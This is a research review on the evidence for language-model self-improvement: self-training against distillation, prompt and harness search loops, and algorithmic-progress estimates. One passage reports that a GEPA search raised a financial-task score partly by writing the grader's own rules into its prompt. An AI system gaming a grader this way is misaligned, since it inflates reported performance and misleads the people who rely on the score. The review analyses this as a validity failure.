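Researchers usually set m to 1. The untrained model failed all 128 attempts on 25 of 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. In a second evaluation, the same model solved 7 of those 25, which gives an expansion rate of 0.280 without any training.

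Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a small chance of success. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time, and it then has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. One of the seven problems required a probability with a denominator of 2^15. The untrained model usually used 2^15 − 1 instead, but avoided the mistake once in its second 128 attempts. A distilled model solved the same problem 49 times out of 128. With m set to 1, both results count equally as expansion.

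Each of the seven false expansions rested on one correct answer, so requiring two (m = 2) reduced the rate to zero in that single comparison. Each training run in the study had begun with a new evaluation of the same untrained model, which gave Xu and colleagues eleven evaluations and 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across all the pairs, the expansion rate with m = 2 averaged 0.058, and the highest was 0.136. One model trained on its own majority answers had a rate of 0.048, slightly below the average without training.

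Raising m to 5 brought the false rate down to 0.003, but a threshold that high would miss small real improvements. The right threshold also varies, since on MATH-500 the false rate with m = 2 was 0.128. The replacement test has no such threshold:

1. Combine the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem.
2. For each problem, compare the trained model's successes in 128 attempts with the untrained model's successes in 1,408. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this good if the model has not improved.
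3. Adjust for testing 60 problems at once, so that no more than about 5% of the detected improvements should be false on average.

If the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solves it once, the probability of this happening by luck is 128/1,536, or 8.3%. For two successes, the probability is (128 × 127)/(1,536 × 1,535), or 0.7%. In the first distillation run, the cutoff after the adjustment was about 0.95%, so the trained model had to solve such a problem at least twice for it to count as an improvement.

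Xu and colleagues checked the test for false alarms by treating each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained one. The test detected no improvement in any of them. With so few evaluations, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 24%.

### What survived the null control

The study compared several training methods over three rounds of 256 practice problems each, giving every method the same problems. Two methods trained the model on its own solutions, keeping either the correct ones (STaR) or those that agreed with the majority answer. A third used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the majority answer. Distillation used solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. The three methods that filtered solutions kept similar numbers of them.

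Twenty-two AIME problems were hard enough to test for expansion. In 1,408 attempts, the untrained model had solved 12 of them one to five times each and had never solved the other 10. The table shows how many of the 22 problems the model improved on in each run.

| Training | Runs | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved, of 12 rarely solved | Improved, of 10 never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority answers | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
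| Own correct answers (STaR) | 1 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, majority reward | 1 | +1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 | 6 to 7 | 2 to 4 |

Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems in each run, while self-training (STaR) improved results on 0 to 2. Distillation also raised accuracy far more overall, but a regression that allowed for each method's general gain still found that distillation increased the odds of success on these problems by a further factor of about 6.8 compared with STaR. STaR also had an extra effect on these problems, though a smaller one, so the two methods may differ in degree rather than in kind.

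The evidence is inconclusive for the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved. Over all the runs, distillation improved 5 of them and self-training improved 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, no self-training run produced more than one correct answer in 128 on any of these problems. This conflicts with the two self-training improvements detected in its table, because one correct answer is not enough to detect an improvement.

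### What self-training damaged

To check whether training made the model worse at some problems, Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. STaR raised average accuracy on them from 55.0% to 60.6%, with 149 problems learned and 106 lost. Training on majority answers raised it to 59.0%, with 145 learned and 88 lost. An untrained model put through the same procedure typically appeared to learn 10 problems and lose 8.

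More than half of the losses were larger than any change the untrained model showed. One problem was to find the number of ones minus the number of zeros in the binary form of 199. The untrained model answered correctly in 104 of 128 attempts, but after training on majority answers, the model was right in only 8. In the paper's printed example, the trained model still wrote the correct binary number but miscounted the ones.

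The counts overstate how much a model would forget on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that the model could easily get either right or wrong. STaR lost only one of the 200 MATH-500 problems. The balance of gains and losses also varied between seeds. On a subset of 175 problems, the model trained on majority answers lost about half as many problems as it gained with one seed, but lost more than it gained with the other two.

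The study does not establish how much damage distillation did. The distilled model copied its teacher's long-winded style, and after one round 65.3% of its answers ran into the token limit, up from 16.5%. Under the usual scoring, it appeared to lose 177 problems, more than either self-training method. Its accuracy on the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though those problems may have been easier. All three reinforcement learning runs on the harder practice problems failed for a more serious reason, which was that the models ended up repeating themselves endlessly.

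All the trained models started from Qwen3-8B, and training lasted only three rounds, or about 270 steps for the methods that used filtered solutions. The practice problems were also much easier than AIME, which made expansion unlikely. The results therefore do not contradict ProRL's, and they do not cover methods in which a model sets itself harder problems as it improves.

### When the model judges its own answers

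Part of the difference between self-training and distillation may come from the filter. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared two filters, a model's own judgement and an answer key, in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. To filter its own answers, the model wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. DPO training then favoured the solutions the model had judged right over those it had judged wrong.

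One round of self-training raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, from 31.0% to 40.7%. One round with an answer key instead of the model's own judgement raised it to 46.6%. More elaborate self-training reached 44.8%, and the best result with an answer key was 53.3%. On the hardest puzzles, which have six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round of self-training and to 21.4% after one round with the key.

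The gap depended on the model. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% by revising its solutions using its own feedback, compared with 53.6% with the answer key. A model with 1 billion parameters gained only 0.6 points from self-training. A model may therefore need some minimum ability before its judgements are accurate enough to help. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether the gains came from sharpening or expansion.

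Gains can disappear with further training even when the filter is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the solutions. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Depending on which checkpoint is evaluated, the same run shows a gain of 56 points or a loss of nearly 25.

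This was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared across several seeds when Lin trained in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps. On average, pass@1 ended each stage about 17 points below its peak with both REINFORCE and GRPO. GRPO still finished higher, at 20.7% against 11.8% for REINFORCE. Continuing from each stage's best checkpoint and limiting the length of the next stage raised the REINFORCE result to 22.2% over three seeds.

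### A gain that passed a null control

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, found a clear improvement with a null control. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in Lua and predicted what each would print. A Lua interpreter then ran each program to get the correct output. Programs whose output the model mispredicted at least once in four attempts joined the training data, which grew from 300 to 900 and then 2,100 programs over three rounds. Each round started again from the original model and trained it on all the programs collected so far.

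The untrained model gave the same verdicts on all 889 exam questions when Schröder tested it twice, so there was no noise of the kind that Xu and colleagues found. It answered 12 correctly, and the four models trained with different seeds answered about 190 to 240. But Schröder had built the exam from questions that the model had previously failed, which made an apparent improvement more likely. A fresh exam of 2,340 questions removed that bias:

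| Model | Correct on the fresh exam |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 16.7% |
| Trained once on 2,100 programs written by the untrained model | 14.6% |

The total gain was 8.4 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 12.4. The first round's large gain on the original exam almost disappeared, so most of it had come from the choice of questions. The last row of the table tests whether repeated rounds help beyond supplying more data. The three rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the interval, from −0.2 to 4.6, includes zero.

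Schröder also retrained the third-round models on the same data with new seeds. Average accuracy hardly changed, but one retrained model differed enough from its original to pass the study's significance test for improvement. Of the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, one model got 87 and the other got 57. Testing an untrained model twice measures only the noise in the test, while this second control also measures the noise in training.

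The interpreter supplied the correct outputs, so the model did not learn from its own answers alone. Training also did not take the model beyond what it could already do. The model had to answer immediately in these tests, and when Schröder let the untrained model reason first, it answered at least 47.3% of the fresh exam correctly.

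## Do automatic searches over prompts and agent software find better designs?

A language model can get better at a task without any change to its parameters if someone improves its prompt or its harness. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model acts as an agent. Engineers used to make these improvements by hand, reading failed attempts and rewriting the text or code. In many systems a language model now does this work, sometimes the same one that does the task, and the developers often call the result self-improvement.

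### The keep-if-better loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. Take the current prompt or harness (the incumbent) and score it on a small set of tasks.
2. Show a language model the incumbent and some of its failures, and ask for one or more revisions.
3. Score each revision on the same tasks.
4. If the best revision scores higher than the incumbent, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise keep the old one.
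5. Return to step 2, using the same tasks again.

Step 4 keeps the highest of several noisy scores, so the selection formula for the best of several candidates applies, and the loop makes one such choice after another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what a loop with one revision per round would show if no revision were any better than the starting version. Assume that the errors in the scores are independent. Revision number i then replaces the incumbent only if it has the highest of the i + 1 scores so far, which has a probability of 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted revisions out of N is therefore

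1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N + 1)

For 99 revisions, this comes to 4.2. If each score has noise of 5 points, the last incumbent will score about 12.5 points above the first on average. A useless search would therefore produce a log with about four accepted changes and a rising score. In practice, the rise would usually be smaller because the revisions are scored on the same tasks.

### How often a rewrite helps

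Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks. The models sorted questions into 50 types in TREC, sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types in Banking77, and solved math word problems in GSM8K. Each run started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question.", and usually lasted 15 or 20 generations of four rewrites. In some runs, they also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to see how many really helped. The table gives the share of rewrites that improved on the current instructions and the average change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

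| Model and task | First generation | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 100% (+6.8) | 8% (−13.5) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, TREC | 100% (+4.9) | 15% (−7.2) |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, TREC | 100% (+25.9) | 7% (−9.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 0% (−11.5) | 4% (−10.0) |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion, Banking77 | 100% (+14.0) | 20% (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 0% (−7.7) | 39% (−2.3) |

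Each first-generation figure comes from only four or eight rewrites. On TREC, where the starting sentence contained very little information, almost any longer instruction helped. After the first generation, most rewrites lowered performance in every setting Hu and Tang tried, and using a larger model to write them made little difference.

A small selection set does not reliably screen out harmful rewrites. With 16 items, one extra correct answer adds 6.25 points and is enough for a rewrite to replace the current prompt. GEPA, a popular prompt optimizer, screens rewrites on an even smaller sample, often three examples, before scoring them on a full validation set. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 rewrites that had passed such a check. On the full validation set, 233 scored higher than the prompt they came from, 54 scored the same and 171 scored lower. The size of the improvement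 on the three examples was almost unrelated to the change on the full set, with a correlation of 0.08.

### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running new loops, with eight seeds per setting, to measure how far a loop's score departs from real accuracy. They varied the number of selection items but drew the failures shown to the rewriting model from a separate pool, so a larger selection set did not also give the model more information. The table shows the loops' final results in percentage points. The last two columns give the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy.

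| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess score, 16 items | Excess score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the loops ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their real accuracy on held-out items. With 256, the excess was only 1 to 5 points. On TREC, the search still found much better instructions, and more selection items helped it find them. On Banking77, it found no better instructions, although the score on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points. The selection scores alone would make both searches look successful.

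The TREC gains also depend on how bare the starting sentence was. Hu and Tang restarted the loop for Qwen3.5 from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. Across the four runs they had planned for each task, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

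They found the same problem in the validation scores of GEPA and of MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them. All the results below come from searches that used 16 validation items.

| Search | Task | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA from one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
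| GEPA from one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 from one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

When Hu and Tang started GEPA from one sentence and ran it for longer, the gain it reported on TREC was 26.5 points too high. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was 6.6 points, in the last row of the table. These errors matter to people who run an optimizer on their own task and trust the score it prints. They do not affect the results in the original GEPA paper, which used separate test sets.

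A larger validation set made GEPA's scores far more accurate but did not help it find better prompts. With a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA could build a pool of 91 candidate prompts using 16 validation items, but only 9 using 256. The real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, so the larger number of candidates seems to have made up for the noisier choice between them. MIPROv2, which considers the same number of instructions in either case, gained 5.8 points on TREC with 16 items and 11.4 with 256, but the larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations.

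### How a lucky incumbent can block improvements

Reusing the selection items has another effect, because the incumbent's luck counts against every later candidate:

error in the measured gain = error in the candidate's score − error in the incumbent's score

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scores 70% on the selection items. The loop would then reject a rewrite that scores its true accuracy of 65%, even though the rewrite is 5 points better. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Lock-in would also block many harmful rewrites, so it could help or hurt overall.

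The paper's results are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. With 16 items, the incumbent's excess score grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20. After a loop had replaced its starting prompt, the measured gain from each further accepted change was too high by 5.2 points on average, whereas the paper's model predicted 9.7 points for fresh items. Lock-in would explain the smaller error, because a rewrite would first have to overcome the incumbent's luck.

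It is less clear that loops miss many useful rewrites this way. In the runs that scored every rewrite on the held-out items, 16% of the rewrites in generations 11 to 20 beat the incumbent on those items, but only 1.7% beat it on the selection items. Most of the apparent missed improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, and only 2.3% of the rewrites beat the incumbent by more than that. Drawing new selection items in every generation should remove lock-in, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three seeds.

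### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before replacing the current version. Hu and Tang compared a rule that accepts any higher score with McNemar's test at the 5% level. With 16 items, the test is very strict. A rewrite that fixes four items and breaks none fails, because the chance of a result that good from luck alone is 1/2⁴, or 6.3%. A rewrite has to fix at least five items to pass.

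Over eight TREC runs with the smallest model, the test accepted two changes, neither of them harmful. The simple rule accepted 22, including four harmful ones, and still finished 7.4 points ahead. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the simple rule finished 12.3 points ahead. When early rewrites bring large real gains, a rule that rejects nearly every change loses more by missing improvements than it gains by avoiding harmful changes.

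Two less strict rules did not beat the simple one either. One chose a rewrite using half the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Across all the settings with 16 items, it finished 1.6 points behind the simple rule. The other adjusted each measured gain using estimates from earlier runs of how often rewrites help and by how much. It finished 2.1 points behind, with an interval from −4.3 to 0.1, so a large average benefit is unlikely. Adjusting thresholds this way did improve single decisions on fresh items, mainly because fewer changes were accepted. Corrected inference can improve the estimate of the final gain, but it cannot recover a good rewrite the loop has already rejected.

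### Searched prompts on new examples

Some searches keep their advantage on examples that weren't used in the search. GEPA, a prompt search, normally shows its rewriting model three examples of the current prompt's work, taken in random order. AdaGEPA, a modified version, replaces at most one of them with an example chosen to expose a known weakness of the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested it on Schema-Guided Dialogue, a set of conversations in which the model has to keep track of what the user wants from a service. An answer counts as correct only if the model's entire record of what the user wants is right. They ran the comparison three times, and the table shows AdaGEPA's lead over GEPA on new dialogues, in percentage points.

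| Comparison | Half the budget, familiar services | Half the budget, new services | Full budget, familiar services | Full budget, new services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (5 pairs of runs) | +8.85 | +5.96 | +8.27 | +3.46 |
| Second (5 pairs) | +4.04 | +5.71 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| Third (10 pairs) | +5.58 | +2.02 | +2.21 | −0.38 |

At half the budget, AdaGEPA's lead on the validation examples was 4.81, 2.88 and 2.12 points in the three comparisons, so its lead on new dialogues was about as large or larger. Most of the lead disappeared in the later comparisons once both methods had used their full budget. AdaGEPA therefore seems to find good prompts sooner, but there is little evidence that it ends up with better ones. The choice of example also mattered, since replacing one of the three examples at random did not improve the search.

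These figures compare two searches with each other, so they do not measure how much either improved on the starting prompt. GEPA's gain of about 19 points on TREC in Hu and Tang's tests is better evidence that a search can improve a prompt's performance on new examples.

Prompt search may help stronger models less. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried four kinds of prompt search on models that reason before answering, and most brought no measurable gain. On 190 difficult science questions, five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and a run with the original prompt scored 87.3%. Yang and Li argue that a better prompt can correct mistakes of format or procedure but cannot supply missing knowledge.

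The exception was a financial analysis task, on which GEPA raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-6 from 0.70 to 0.89 on held-out examples. Yang and Li found that the new prompt contained some of the grader's own rules, which GEPA had worked out from feedback on failed answers. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to these rules and about 0.105 to better instructions, for a reported total of 0.14, but the two scores differ by 0.19. The size of the gain would be uncertain even without this discrepancy, because the standard held-out set had only 20 examples. The prompt had partly adapted to the scoring rule, which is a failure of construct validity, and testing on held-out examples could not have revealed this because the same grader scored them.

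### Harness evolution and repeated attempts

A search over harnesses has more to change than a search over prompts, but it also runs the model many times on the same tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether simply making more attempts would have worked as well. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All four methods started from the same simple harness and had a budget of five attempts per task:

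- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, giving the model a summary of the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution tries all the tasks, revises one shared harness in the light of the results, and repeats.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the tests that decide whether a task is solved, so the models had to judge their own work. In the other, the methods could use those tests as feedback and to choose the final answer. The table gives averages over the three models.

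| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial harness, while repeated sampling did about 4 points better. The smaller differences mean little, because GPT-5.4 mini's score varied even with an unchanged harness. It solved 59.4% of the tasks in one version of the experiment and 56.9% in the other, although each figure was an average of two runs. The untrained model's score in *Phantom Gains* also varied between measurements.

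Wang and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. Average accuracy across three models was 63.2% with both the old and the new harness. With 34 tasks, one run at that accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Averaging over three models and using the same tasks for both harnesses reduces the noise in the comparison, but the test could still have missed an improvement of a few points.

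### Is choosing answers with the tests a fair baseline?

When the tests are available, repeated sampling submits an attempt that passes, if any of its five do, and is then graded on the same tests. Its pass@1 is therefore a pass@5, which is why its two columns in the table match. For harness evolution, pass@1 counts one attempt per task with the chosen harness, whether or not it passes. Most of the 12-point gap between repeated sampling's 82.0% and harness evolution's 69.7% comes from this difference, so the gap is not evidence that evolution made the harness worse.

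The pass@5 column is a fairer comparison, because both methods get credit for any success in five attempts. Repeated sampling leads there by 3 points on average, but the lead would disappear without GPT-5.4 mini, where repeated sampling scored 74.1% and harness evolution scored 64.6%. Repeated sampling led by only 1.6 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and trailed by 2.2 with GPT-5.4.

The baseline is fair for someone who has these 89 tasks, their tests and enough computing time for five attempts at each. It is also a fair answer to the earlier harness papers that Wang and colleagues criticise, which used a benchmark's tests in their search and then reported results on the same benchmark. Without such a baseline, readers could not tell whether a gain came from a better harness or from having five chances to pass.

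A reusable design has other advantages over repeated sampling, however. Developers run the search once and can then use the harness on thousands of new tasks with one attempt each, whereas repeated sampling takes five attempts on every task. Repeated sampling also needs a way to pick out the right attempt, and new tasks often come without tests that could do this. To find out whether the search produced a better design, researchers have to compare the old and new harnesses on new tasks with the same number of attempts. Wang and colleagues did this on 34 tasks and found no gain, but their test was small and covered only one evolution method.

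### Where a new harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better harness to help, because a model with a simple command-line tool can already solve most of the tasks within its ability. So they switched to long games in which an agent must work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. They compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, this time starting from well-engineered harnesses.

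ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on how efficiently they complete game levels compared with people. On its 25 public games, with 2,000 actions per game, harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude's score rose on 19 games and fell on four. Some of the gain came from small tools the agents wrote for themselves, such as one that compares successive frames. Saved notes alone raised Claude's average to only 59.3. On five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

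The gains are large, and the comparison method had the same budget, so extra attempts do not explain them. But the agent adapted its harness to each game and kept its best score on that game. The result shows that changing the harness is a good way to learn a particular game, but it does not show whether the changes would help with another.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models to improve a reusable harness for another model, which stayed the same. The models could test their changes on 160 tasks, and the researchers then scored each final harness on 448 others. The initial harness scored 29.7. The best final harness, from GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, which was 16.6 points higher and close to the 47.5 of a harness written by people.

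About 13 of the 16.6 points gained came from tasks that require searching for information, which make up two of the five source benchmarks. The score on these tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while the score on office tasks rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The initial harness had little more than a command-line tool, and the models improved it largely by adding ways to navigate the web.

Huang and colleagues also tried candidate tasks with 12 harnesses and favoured those on which the generally better harnesses did better. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare how well models improve harnesses, but it makes the gains larger than they would be on ordinary tasks. The result still shows that an automatic search can produce a better harness for unfamiliar tasks, at least when the initial one lacks something important. Terminal-Bench left less room for this kind of improvement.

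### What studies of self-improvement test

The most ambitious claim for such loops is recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. For their census, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for this phrase and close variants. They found 173 records up to October 17, 2026. Of these, 114 reported an experiment with a working improvement loop, and 90 of those 114 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

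| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method at an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two runs of the whole loop, each with a separate test of the result | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Equal-budget comparison of an earlier and a later improvement procedure from the same starting point | 4 of the 26 that claim a better procedure (15%) |

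Tests on tasks not used in the search can show that the final system is better, but not that the loop would succeed again, which takes repeated runs, or that the system has become better at making improvements. Gains that grow from round to round are not enough to show the latter, because the system being improved also changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems that both score zero, one of which any procedure can improve by 0.1 and the other by 0.8. If an early procedure works on the first system and a later one on the second, the later procedure will look far better even if the two procedures are identical.

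Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both procedures the same starting system and the same budget. MetaRSI, one of the four studies that did so, made two copies of a system. The original procedure improved one copy by 4.9 points, and an updated version improved the other by 7.2. In STOP, another of the four, the updated procedure helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. Of the 26 studies, 23 reported some comparison of procedures, but most tested something else, such as whether a run goes better if the procedure is allowed to change.

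Some of the census figures are uncertain because coders often disagreed. A language model proposed the initial codes, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. A separate human coder checked the comparisons of improvement procedures. The two sets of codes for whether a study had a suitable comparison agreed in 72% of cases (0.50 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The final figures for these comparisons use the human coder's judgements, but people have not individually checked most of the other codes.

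The errors probably make the field look better than it is. Of the 22 studies in the human-coded sample that claimed recursive self-improvement, 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% reported tests of repeated runs. The figures in the full census were 60% and 22%. The sample is small, and the census records only what papers report, so a system may have improved even if its paper reports no such test.

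In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results showed that gains carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that revises its own harness, raised its accuracy on the 60 tasks used in its search by 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%. On two separate software benchmarks, the same harness made substantial but much smaller gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points. In a robotics study, a loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted changes that had passed its tests, including trials on new scenes, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn.

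## How much of the field's overall progress comes from better algorithms?

Language models as a whole have improved far more than any gain of one method over another in the re-tests above, but their developers used more computation, more data and better algorithms at the same time. To separate these causes, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computation it saves. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss as an old one with half the computation, its efficiency gain is 2×.

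### Crediting progress to the calendar

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected more than 200 results that language models from 2012 to 2023 had achieved on three standard collections of text, and fitted a formula for the loss L:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other letters are fitted constants. N and D determine the amount of computation, because training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations.

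The two factors containing Y shrink each year, so a later model has a lower predicted loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The method attributes the whole difference to algorithms. The amount of data needed to get the same effect falls at a rate of b/β per year. If b/β is 0.7, for example, developers need half as much data after one year.

Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000×. Developers also used about a million times more computation, and Ho and colleagues estimate that this increase accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

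The researchers called the 22,000× a naive extrapolation, since no two models in their data showed a gain that large. The year terms also include the effect of any improvement in the quality of the training text. Because larger models and better algorithms arrived together, their effects are hard to separate. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate of about 3× a year but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

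### Selection bias in the year term

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they don't, and that developers can judge their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data to use. Leaving out model size and E, Whitfill writes the true relationship as

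ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

where ε is how much better a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that year. Nobody outside the company can observe ε, so researchers fit the equation without it.

If developers with better algorithms use less data because they can match their competitors without more, a developer with good algorithms and little data may reach the same loss as one with poor algorithms and a lot of data. The fit then underestimates the effect of data, which makes β too low. Since the amount of data also grew over the years, the fit attributes some of its effect to time, which makes b too high. Both errors raise b/β, so the estimate overstates algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, both errors reverse and the estimate is too low.

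Whitfill considers either case possible. In simulations using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5. These figures depend heavily on Whitfill's assumption about how much algorithms vary between developers.

The 2024 study estimated a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Whitfill tentatively concludes from this difference that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, although the two values could differ for many other reasons. If applied to the whole estimate, this correction would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years, or progress of about 12% a year. Controlled experiments have since found faster progress than that even in small models, so selection bias is unlikely to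 explain the entire difference in β.

A partial remedy is to add a term for each developer, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last thirds of this period, or roughly 3.5× a year. For the highest-scoring models, computation still explained 80% to 90% of performance.

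This removes the bias from lasting differences between companies, but not from differences between one company's models. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The estimate is still biased if companies spend more computation on their most promising designs.

### Tracing the gain to particular innovations

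Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets both the algorithm and the amount of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. They started from two network designs: the LSTM, the older design that did well when researchers re-tuned it in 2017, and the Transformer, which was introduced that year and is now the basis of nearly all large language models.

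Most of the changes, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the innovations together achieved only 7.9×. The researchers then multiplied this by estimates from other work for better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts models (2×), which use only part of the network for each token. The total was about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

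Much of the missing gain may come from innovations that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted the loss to

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

where C is the computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss E. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. Its efficiency gain was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one. The table shows what the researchers get when they extend these curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. The factors multiply, so the shares use their logarithms.

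| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

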